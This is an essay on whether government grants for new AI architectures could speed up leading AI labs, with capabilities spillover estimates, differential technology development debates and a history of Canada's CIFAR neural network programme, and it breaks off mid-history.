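# Capabilities spillover from public funding of new AI architectures

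## Why funding different kinds of AI could speed up the leading ones

Most AI systems in wide use today, including chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks that share a single design. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the network on examples. Its architecture specifies the order of those operations, what information reaches each one, and how much the network can carry forward from what it has already processed. Training the same architecture on different data can produce quite different systems, and the same data may yield a better or cheaper model in one architecture than in another.

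Most leading language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then move information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a list called a query and multiplies it with a matching list, called a key, for every token so far to get a score for each. It then adds in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. In "the river burst its bank", the numbers for "bank" come to include information from "river". Other layers rework each token's numbers separately, and after many rounds the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

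The transformer's main predecessor in language work, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), read text one token at a time and compressed everything it had read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips. But it also has to compare the tokens with one another. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons each time the network applies attention, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Alternative architectures, which replace the transformer or change its core, are often designed to reduce this computation. State-space models, for example, keep a compressed running summary of the text. Other alternatives include neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or search, and brain-inspired systems, which borrow from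 the way nerve cells work.

Governments that fund research on new AI architectures usually hope to lower costs, depend less on foreign firms, or increase the variety of designs, and one programme may have all three aims. They seek lower costs through algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A more efficient design would let universities and smaller companies train models they cannot afford now. Independence matters because a handful of companies, most of them American, own the largest models and data centres. A country that cannot match their spending may hope to lead in a design they have neglected.

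The safety reason for funding several kinds of AI is that if every advanced system has the same design, one flaw in it could affect them all, as one blight can destroy a harvest where farmers plant a single crop. If each design has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, using one design everywhere leaves a 10% chance that all systems are flawed. With two designs whose flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 19%. This diversity hedge therefore helps where people can fall back on the sound systems when others fail, but where one badly flawed system is enough to cause a disaster, adding a second design of equal risk makes disaster more likely.

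### From a research grant to a faster frontier

A capabilities spillover is an advance in general AI ability that results from work funded for another purpose. Safety research has the same problem, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls "capabilities externalities." *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that many supposed measures of safety are closely tied to general capability. The argument that grants for new architectures have the same side effect involves several steps, and each rests on an assumption. Suppose a national agency pays a university group to design a network that can read long documents without comparing every pair of tokens. According to the argument, the design would improve general ability, the improvement would become known, leading laboratories would copy it and add their own computing power, powerful systems would arrive sooner, and safety work would have less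 time.

Funding a new architecture speeds up the leading AI systems only if the funded group succeeds and its result works across many tasks. A network that is good at reading genome sequences and poor at everything else would not advance them. The grant also has to be the cause of the advance. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, observes in *Differential Technology Development* that independent inventors sometimes reach the same result at about the same time because the preconditions are in place. Other technologies are "sleeping beauties", known for a long time before anyone makes the right investment. A grant brings an idea forward by a few months at most if three companies are about to find it anyway, but it could bring a sleeping beauty forward by years.

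The safest assumption in the argument is probably that the gain will become known. Public agencies usually want published results, academic careers depend on them, and a company can always hire the people who made the discovery. Sandberg gives the Cold War example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. The authorities saw no significant military or economic value in the work, and the censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project. The Soviet Union had supported the research but got less from it than the United States, which had the money and the engineers to build on it.

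Leading laboratories will copy the university's idea only if it fits the chips and software they already use, keeps working at a larger scale than its inventors could test, and is new to them. The last condition is far from certain, because these laboratories do a lot of unpublished research. If all three conditions hold, the developers with the most computing power may gain the most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers and LSTMs at different levels of prediction error. The LSTM used computation 7.9 times less efficiently at a fairly high error, and 29 times less efficiently at a lower error, which takes a larger training run to reach. In contrast, choosing the better of two common training procedures, or updating an early transformer to a modern one, gave about the same advantage at every scale. One change of architecture is weak evidence for a general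 rule, but it is the closest precedent for what the grant is meant to achieve, and large developers gained the most from it.

Copying an advance brings powerful systems sooner only if the laboratories use the savings to build stronger models. They could offer cheaper service instead, or a shortage of data, chips or electricity could hold them back anyway. How much time one such advance might save needs a separate estimate.

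Whether safety work then suffers depends on how much its progress depends on time. If researchers improve their understanding of AI at a steady pace each year, they lose two years of work when stronger systems arrive two years early. If they can learn most of what they need only from stronger systems, early arrival sets them back less. A change of architecture can also harm safety work in a way that an ordinary speed-up does not, because a tool for inspecting a transformer's attention layers may be useless on a network that has none.

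### A faster frontier, wider access and national catch-up

A grant meant for small firms and universities could also help the leading companies, because a better architecture has two effects. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate them in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, an AI system's performance *p* depends on the computation *b* used to train it, so *p = f(b)*, where *f* stands for algorithmic efficiency. The amount of computation depends on the money invested, *i*, and on hardware prices, so *b = h(i)* and therefore *p = f(h(i))*. A better architecture raises *f*, so a given sum of money buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. It also lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. As an example of falling cost, they cite an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard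 test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021 because of better hardware and better algorithms together.

A hypothetical example shows both effects together. Suppose the leading developer has 100 units of computing power, a smaller one has 10, and someone publishes a method that makes each unit do the work of four. The leader can now do what used to take 400 units, so the frontier has moved. The smaller developer can do what used to take 40, but it is still ten times behind and has not even reached the leader's old position of 100.

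National catch-up requires a gain that the leaders do not share. If the smaller developer keeps the method secret, the comparison is 100 against 40 and the frontier stays where it was. A published result cannot provide such a gain by itself, but it can narrow the gap if useful performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little to gain. General-purpose AI has no obvious ceiling. If a new architecture's advantage also grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, publication would widen the gap that the government hoped to close.

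The dangers differ as well. With a faster frontier, dangerous capabilities appear sooner and, by the reasoning of Pilz and colleagues, first in the models of the largest investors. Regulators can then address the worst risks by watching a few companies, "at least for a time". Wider access shortens that time because more developers become able to train a model with the same dangerous capability. As for catch-up by one country, *Safety Not Guaranteed* models technology races between states, and in its model a lagging country that is not very capable, or is only a moderate rival of the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Helping it catch up can therefore add a second state that deploys the technology before anyone has learned how to make it safe. A government may still want to catch up for the sake of independence, but this is a different effect from the faster frontier that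 its critics usually have in mind.

### Differential technology development

The principle most often applied to such choices is differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Sandberg finds an early form of it among the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by developing and spreading knowledge of how to defend cities. The modern term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that someone will almost always develop a commercially attractive technology despite a ban, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against tiny self-replicating machines before the machines.

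In that first statement, Bostrom treated advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them, in which case he counted them as an advantage. Governments that fund AI for national independence reason in a similar way. Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help against other dangers. So the principle as he first stated it did not count faster AI as a harm. Judging it harmful requires a separate view about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much preparation it needs.

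In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a risky field, and scientists who protest that this is futile because somebody somewhere will develop any feasible technology. Bostrom accepted that this might be true in the long run, but replied that funding can still change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, all of which matter. He also noted that researchers almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their own budgets. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea, reproduces these passages at length.

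An agency that funds new architectures would be inconsistent in the same way if it promised a breakthrough that would not otherwise happen, but dismissed the spillover because others would have found the same thing just as soon. Bostrom saw one way to make the position coherent. A technology might bring a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and a larger harm to the whole world. If the harm will come regardless, even a fairly altruistic government may decide to take the benefit, though every other government can reason in the same way.

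The idea reached a wider policy audience through *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). Governments had deliberately brought low-emission technologies forward, and the paper proposed doing something similar for risks from synthetic biology and AI. Its claims became more modest in revision. The original abstract proposed a "responsible innovation principle", while the revised preprint offers one lens among several, which can suggest options for fuller assessment. The peer-reviewed version appeared under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, started a related movement known as def/acc. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as putting more weight on accelerating defence than on holding back offence.

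Among the technologies worth speeding up, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish those that reduce the risk of another technology from those that replace it, and this distinction matters most for funding AI designs. Some technologies reduce risk by modifying the risky technology, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the group's own summary, calls these safety technologies. Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and protect people from it. Low-risk substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, and people use them instead. Solar power is the standard example.

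Supporters of alternative architectures usually want to replace a riskier design with a safer one, for example a transformer whose reasoning people cannot check with a system whose reasoning they can. This reduces risk only if the new design is actually safer and developers use it instead of the riskier one. A design that is different but no safer may be useful as a hedge, but replacing transformers with it would not achieve this goal.

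A public programme might develop a promising new architecture, only for the leading laboratories to take from it a single component that makes their transformers cheaper to run. They would drop the rest, including whatever made the design easier to check. Transformers would remain in use with the same flaws, and the laboratories could afford to train larger ones. Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with layers of another kind, are harder to judge because one would have to test whether the safer property survives the mixing.

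Solar panels displaced other sources of power because they became cheap; Sandberg cites a fall in price of about 20% for every doubling of the total volume shipped. An alternative architecture would also have to compete on cost and ability before anyone gave up transformers for it. But the more competitive it is, the more the laboratories stand to gain by copying parts of it. A programme that presents the new architecture as both a hedge and a substitute should specify which it would count as success, since a hedge needs both designs to stay in use and a substitute is meant to replace the other.

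### Objections to the principle

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies reduce risk. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike is both a deterrent and a means of devastation. A missile shield looks defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control them. An army can use a vaccine as a weapon by denying it to the other side. Geoengineering might limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often find the answer in such cases obvious but give opposite answers. Bostrom himself recommended both superintelligence and surveillance in a 2002 list, which illustrates the problem.

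Sandberg concedes much of this. The Ufimtsev story comes from him, and he asks what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors could not recognise the value of stealth technology. He answers that an unreliable judgement can still be useful in favourable cases. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature, as with the power of nuclear weapons, when a technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. He expects the principle to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. This seriously limits its use here, because new neural network architectures are among the most general-purpose technologies. Nielsen advises having independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds review each line of work repeatedly. For a grant programme, that would mean reviewing the spillover risk as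 results come in, because people know least about it at the application stage.

Another objection is that protective technologies often depend on the risky ones, so slowing the risky ones can also slow the protective ones. Nobody could have designed a seat belt before there were cars. AI companies make a similar argument when they say they must build stronger systems to learn how to control them. Nielsen thinks they are right about the narrow problem of making a given system do what its makers intend, but he fears that the same work will also produce more capable systems that nobody has made safe.

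Sandbrink and colleagues reply that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology, because a protective measure that has to follow the technology can still arrive sooner than it otherwise would. Sandberg adds that it is better to start early where possible, because safety features added to a finished system often do little. The locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons became mandatory in the 1960s, but the military resented them, was slow to fit them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. The difficulty of adding safety later is perhaps the best argument for funding safer architectures, since an architecture is hard to change once an industry has built its chips and software around it. This argument supports only programmes whose designs are safer from the start.

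Finally, no single funder is in charge. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that *Thinking Out Loud* quotes, that delay may be difficult where no single actor or small coordinated group leads the field. Sandberg's examples support this. When the US government restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, private funders carried on and some states stepped in. If an agency declines to fund a risky architecture, another country may fund it.

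Sandberg is encouraged that a protective technology needs only one willing sponsor, but the same is true of a project that does more harm than good. If twenty agencies independently assess such a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one approves it is about 88%. Sandberg proposes that funders coordinate, or at least share what they know before any of them decides.

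## How much sooner one breakthrough could bring advanced AI

Funders who share what they know about a project also need a common unit for measuring the harm they fear. The simplest is time, meaning how many days or months earlier the grant would bring a dangerous level of AI ability. Nobody can observe this, but a short formula gives a rough estimate.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year. A breakthrough that improves it by a factor *G* delivers at once what ordinary progress would have delivered in *T* years, where *r* to the power *T* equals *G*. Solving for *T* gives

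*T* = ln *G* / ln *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate *r* at about 6, which means that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a sixth every year. At that rate a doubling of efficiency is worth 0.39 years, or 4.6 months, and a tenfold gain is worth about 15 months. A hundredfold gain is worth only twice as much as a tenfold one, because ordinary progress compounds too.

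Most grants produce no breakthrough, so the estimate needs discounts:

expected months gained = 12 × *p* × *c* × *s* × ln *G* / ln *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the funded work succeeds in time. The counterfactual factor, *c*, is the chance that nobody else would have found the same result before the date that matters, which might be the day a company first trains a system that can do AI research unaided. If another group would have found it by then, the funding does not change the methods laboratories have on that date. The factor *s* is the share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that survives in large-scale use. If *s* is 0.5, a tenfold gain in a university experiment becomes a gain of about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) in a commercial model. If the laboratories cannot use the idea, *s* is zero.

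For a tenfold gain, the expected effect is 3.5 days with low inputs (*p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.3, *s* = 0.5) and about 2.5 months with high inputs (*p* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *s* = 1). Both sets of inputs are invented for illustration. These averages combine a large chance of no effect with a small chance of a big one. With the high inputs, there is a 16% chance that advanced AI arrives 15 months sooner and an 84% chance of no effect.

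Both results overestimate how much sooner a powerful system would arrive, because laboratories also use more computing power every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks (2020)* observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a figure that the computation behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Multiplying this by 6 gives a combined *r* of about 25, and a tenfold breakthrough is then worth 8.6 months. The expected effect shrinks to 2 days with the low inputs and about six weeks with the high ones. The version with *r* = 6 is still useful, but only for estimating how much ordinary research on algorithms the breakthrough replaces.

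| Yearly improvement *r* | Doubling is worth | Tenfold gain is worth | Expected effect of a tenfold gain, low inputs | Expected effect of a tenfold gain, high inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (slow algorithmic progress) | 7.6 months | 25 months | 5.7 days | 4.0 months |
| 6 (central estimate for algorithms) | 4.6 months | 15 months | 3.5 days | 2.5 months |
| 25 (algorithms and computing power) | 2.6 months | 8.6 months | 2.0 days | 1.4 months |
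| 625 (the same, at twice the pace) | 1.3 months | 4.3 months | 1.0 day | 0.7 months |

A funder can compare these figures with any safety benefits of the programme. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 people work on AI safety. If advanced AI arrives 2 days sooner, they lose between five and six researcher-years, and if it arrives 1.4 months sooner, they lose about 115. A programme that pays ten people to do five years of safety research that would not otherwise happen adds 50 researcher-years. That more than offsets the loss from a 2-day speed-up, but less than half of the loss from a 1.4-month one. The comparison assumes that safety research progresses at a steady pace.

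### How fast AI is already improving

To estimate *r*, Ho and colleagues first put models of very different ability on a single scale. They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 standard tests, then chose the test difficulties and model abilities that best reproduced the scores. Next they estimated how much ability rises when developers use more computation and change nothing else. They used Meta's LLaMA models because each generation came in several sizes with one training recipe. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units whenever computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The leading models were improving by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra computation could explain. Achieving a year of that improvement through computation alone would take about six times as much computation, or exp(0.297/0.168).

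This estimate is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations give values of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. At 50, a tenfold gain equals 7 months of ordinary progress. At 1, the formula gives no answer because ordinary progress would never catch up with the breakthrough.

A second calculation from the same data avoids much of this uncertainty. A tenfold gain in efficiency should raise ability as much as ten times the computation would, which is 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year from all causes together, so the gain equals 0.39/0.55 of a year of progress, or 8.4 months. This is close to the 8.6 months in the table, and using the lowest and highest LLaMA figures instead gives 6 and 10 months. This range is more useful for estimating how much sooner a given ability would arrive than the range from 1 to 50.

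Progress has since sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a similar scale rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in the same month, after which the leading models improved by 0.689 units a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals less than 7 months of progress.

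Progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, appears to have accelerated further in 2026. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that on well-defined tasks the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Twice the pace would halve the time saved by a tenfold gain to 4.3 months, as in the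 table's last row, and 1.4 times the pace would reduce it to about 6 months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its experience may not be typical. If these accounts hold for the frontier in general, *r* for algorithms alone is now well above 6, and even the narrower calculation overstates the effect of one breakthrough.

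A new architecture also improves only part of the process, mainly pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model's reasoning and behaviour through further training. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download and that predict text equally well. Newer ones still scored higher on general ability, improving at 52% of the pace of the best downloadable models (95% range 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress would continue without better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading commercial models. If it does, a laboratory without the new architecture could make up the difference in other ways, which is another reason to divide by the combined rate.

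### How much of a gain survives at scale

The estimate of 6 for *r* assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to test this. The move from LSTMs to transformers suggests that the assumption can fail badly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the transformer's advantage growing from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in models of at most 29 million parameters. Extending the fitted curves gives an advantage of 77-fold at the computation typical of 2017 and, for an early transformer, 352-fold at the computation typical of 2023.

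If a university had measured the transformer only at the smallest of these scales, it would have reported an eightfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 77 is about twice as large as eight and 352 is nearly three times as large, so *s* would have been between 2 and 3. The high inputs above use *s* = 1, so they are not an upper limit. With *s* = 2 and a combined *r* of 25, they give 2.7 months.

The 77-fold figure is extrapolated by a very large factor from small models and rests on one pair of designs. The LSTM tested had a single layer and lacked later improvements to recurrent networks. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so some of the gap may be due to that difference. Still, the figure is not far from earlier estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold for the same transition.

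Gains can also shrink when developers combine them, because two improvements may fix the same weakness. The researchers multiplied the separately measured gains from each change since the LSTM and expected the modern transformer to be 21.7 times as efficient. In the same small-scale test, it was 7.9 times as efficient, which is about two thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. A grant-funded architecture would have to work alongside everything the laboratories have already added, most of which they tuned for transformers.

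Scale also matters for the funder's judgement, because a design might perform worse than a transformer in a small experiment and better in a large one. The university group could then abandon it or publish it as a disappointment, while a company with enough computing power might discover how well it works. The groups that most need public money will struggle to measure how large a gain they have made.

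### How likely success is, and what else a grant sets off

Large gains in algorithmic efficiency have been rare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested changes made to transformers between 2017 and 2023, such as better ways of marking word order, and most of them less than doubled efficiency. The step from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed progress from 2012 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. Only reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering, come close to that gain. By an estimate cited in the same paper, their advantage is equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining computation, though they cost much more to run.

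There were two such changes between 2012 and 2024, or about one every six years. If a five-year programme contains 1% of the world's relevant research and its groups are as good as average, its chance of producing one is a little under 1%. To reach the low input of 5%, the programme would need about 6% of the field's total chance of producing one. Two events are too few to give a reliable rate, and a programme that chooses neglected ideas well could do better than its share of the money. But a 20% chance of a tenfold gain from one programme is far more than the field's record would support. A doubling is more plausible, and with *r* at 25 it would bring advanced AI 2.6 months sooner, before any discount.

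The breakthrough could also come from outside the funded group. The best general evidence on this comes from energy research. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The department might have chosen technologies that were already advancing, in which case patents would have risen anyway. Myers and Lanahan addressed this by using differences between states. Some states top up the federal grants with their own money and others do not, so some firms have more to spend for reasons unrelated to the promise of their technology. According to a technical appendix by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the researchers matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals with classes of patents in an earlier version of the study. This let them count new patents in the technologies the department was promoting, including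 patents by firms that had never received a grant.

The final study, *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022), estimates that for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more because of spillovers. About 60% of the spillovers were inside the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from those the grants funded. If the ratio held for AI, the chance of a useful result somewhere would be up to four times the grantee's own chance, and the low estimate with *r* at 25 would rise from 2 days to 8. A government that pays for AI research to gain an advantage over other countries would have to expect a large share of the results to appear abroad.

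There are good reasons not to apply the ratio directly. Most patents cover small inventions, and nobody knows whether breakthroughs spread in the same proportion. The study shows that more money led to more patents, but someone else might have made the same inventions a few years later, and *c* depends on that. The leading laboratories may also have found the idea already in their unpublished research, and private investors fund rival designs too (see the later discussion of Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge). So *c* is probably lower for AI architectures than for small energy firms. The finding that carries over best is that benefits often land outside the target area. An agency cannot assume that a grant for, say, efficient reading of medical sensors will improve only medical sensors.

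### If progress stalls

All these figures assume that AI keeps improving. As *r* falls towards 1, its logarithm falls towards zero, so the time a breakthrough saves grows without limit. If progress had stopped completely, the right idea would save as many months as the standstill would otherwise have lasted.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to people who dismiss the risks of AI because they think today's language models can never match human intelligence. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid the gamble of pursuing new designs as long as larger models keep getting better. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories tried out proposals they "already have lying around" until one worked. Progress would then resume where it had left off. He also expects a new design to spread faster than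 the transformer did, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up to large scale, which they have now done.

Alexander discusses forecasts, not public funding, but his argument implies that grants for alternative architectures could shorten a plateau. The grants add to the stock of proposals, and even one that nobody had a use for when it appeared could have this effect. Checking whether laboratories have adopted a result, the usual test of influence, would not reveal the effect for years.

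How much one more proposal adds depends on how many there already are. Suppose that each has an independent 10% chance of restarting progress. With three proposals, the chance that all fail is 73%, and a fourth cuts it to 66%. With twenty, the chance is 12%, and one more cuts it to 11%. If failure means a three-year plateau, the extra proposal shortens the expected delay by 2.6 months in the first case and 13 days in the second. If a stall has only a 20% chance of happening, these reductions fall to 16 days and under 3 days. Alexander's own premise, that laboratories have plenty of ideas in reserve, therefore makes any single grant less important. The danger is greater if the reserve is nearly empty or holds only minor variations on the transformer, and supporters of a diversity hedge tend to believe something like this.

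If existing ideas fail to end a plateau, three years is not an extreme assumption for how long it lasts. The Astral Codex Ten essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that anything *n* years old will probably last about *n* more years. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives even odds that an equally important new idea takes more than nine years and a 25% chance that it comes within three. Alexander regards the rule as an upper limit on the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing fast.

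Anthropic, which has published perhaps the most detailed account of any company's own acceleration, considers a stall in AI progress unlikely. Its *When AI builds itself* describes three futures, and in the first, progress flattens, perhaps until someone finds an architecture to replace the transformer. That future would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, and a grant that ended the plateau early would take away some of that time. But a laboratory might respond to a plateau by using existing models more widely and in riskier ways, which would make a longer plateau less beneficial for safety than it appears.

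### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, *c* depended on how many people were working on similar ideas. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on this, and the first ones cover August 2026. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work entirely alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The measured rise therefore depends on a model's rating of its own role.

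*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research ability more directly. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as choosing training data. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computation (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computation, has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

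So *c* must be falling for incremental improvements. If a grant pays for better settings or a new combination of known parts, an AI system at a laboratory could find the same thing within weeks once someone asks the question. With *c* at 0.1 and the other high inputs unchanged, a tenfold gain would be expected to bring advanced AI about 5 days sooner at an *r* of 25, and about half that at twice the pace.

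New kinds of architecture may be different. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. This suggests that fundamental ideas remain scarce, and that a grant for one could have a high *c* even now. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the human experts invented nothing either. They combined known parts in 72% of cases, tuned existing recipes in 20% and modified a component in 8%. Forty hours on one chip is little time and computing power for anybody to invent an architecture. The benchmark also assigns the problems, and choosing a problem may be the hardest part of finding a new architecture.

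Anthropic similarly distinguishes ideas on the scale of the transformer, which "arrive years apart", from most of the progress in between, which consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic says Claude does this second kind of work well. If this is right, AI-led research makes routine improvements easy and a new idea more valuable to a laboratory. When a university paper describes a promising design in rough form, a company's researchers could take a year to develop it by hand, while AI agents might take a few weeks. That would raise *s*, because agents could adapt the idea to the chips and software a company already uses, and *p*, because more half-finished ideas would reach a usable form.

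If each generation of AI helps to build the next, progress accelerates, and a breakthrough saves less time the later it arrives. It saves about as much time as the field would otherwise have needed to make the same advance. A gain that laboratories adopt while progress is slow saves many months, but the same gain saves only weeks once the field could make that advance in weeks. Public programmes often take several years to choose teams, fund them and publish results, so their gains would tend to arrive when they save less time. Some would arrive after the date that matters, which lowers *p*.

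The acceleration could easily have a larger effect than any single grant. As an exercise, Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for the arrival of superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that skill on eight small tasks translates into progress at the scale of a leading laboratory. By comparison, one successful line of publicly funded research would bring advanced AI an estimated 1.4 months sooner with the high inputs and a combined *r* of 25, and 2 days sooner with the low inputs.

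## Canada's support for neural networks before they were popular

The inputs in these estimates are invented, so it helps to look at a past programme that advocates of public research often cite. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded a small programme on neural networks when most computer scientists preferred other methods. Within ten years, the largest technology companies were competing to hire the programme's members.

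CIFAR is a non-profit organisation that brings together researchers from different universities to work on a shared question. According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, its programmes run for five years, most are renewed at least once, and the money comes mainly from the federal and provincial governments. The first programme, on AI and robotics, began in 1983. In 1987 CIFAR offered a fellowship to Geoffrey Hinton, who was working on neural networks in the United States. Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, quotes Hinton as saying that this was part of the reason for moving to Canada. The University of Toronto gave him a post, and NSERC, Canada's main science funding agency, also supported his work.

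Neural networks had a poor reputation by then and kept it for two decades. They had raised high hopes in the 1980s, but other learning methods did better on the small datasets of the 1990s. When Hugo Larochelle, then a doctoral student in Montreal, submitted his first paper on the subject, a reviewer replied, roughly, "The ideas are interesting. But it's using neural networks, so no thank you."

### What the programme paid for

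In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and several colleagues proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) quotes the proposal's aims, which were to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use that understanding to build machines that learn in similar ways. Because better AI was one of the programme's goals from the start, its effect on AI was not strictly a spillover. Hinton led the programme for ten years. Early members included Bengio, Yann LeCun of New York University, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

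According to Hemmadi's *Rogue to vogue* (2023), CIFAR committed $2.5 million over five years. The total for the first ten years may have been about $10 million. Shared among 15 researchers, the initial sum came to about $33,000 each per year, probably not much more than a graduate student cost, so it could not have paid for their laboratories. It paid mainly for members to meet and discuss unfinished work, and from 2005 a week-long summer school brought in students. Professors taught new methods, students presented their research, and everyone wrote code in the afternoons. Sandusky gives 28 places for the first school, while Hemmadi describes about 15 people in a small conference room. One student who attended was Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI.

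The 1987 fellowship gave Hinton time to do research alongside teaching. It may have mattered more than the 2004 programme, but its effect is harder to trace, because without it he would presumably have continued studying neural networks in another country.

### From the 2006 papers to ImageNet

The usual way to train a neural network is backpropagation. The computer compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. In the 1980s this worked poorly for networks with many layers, and many researchers concluded that nobody could train such networks from a random starting point.

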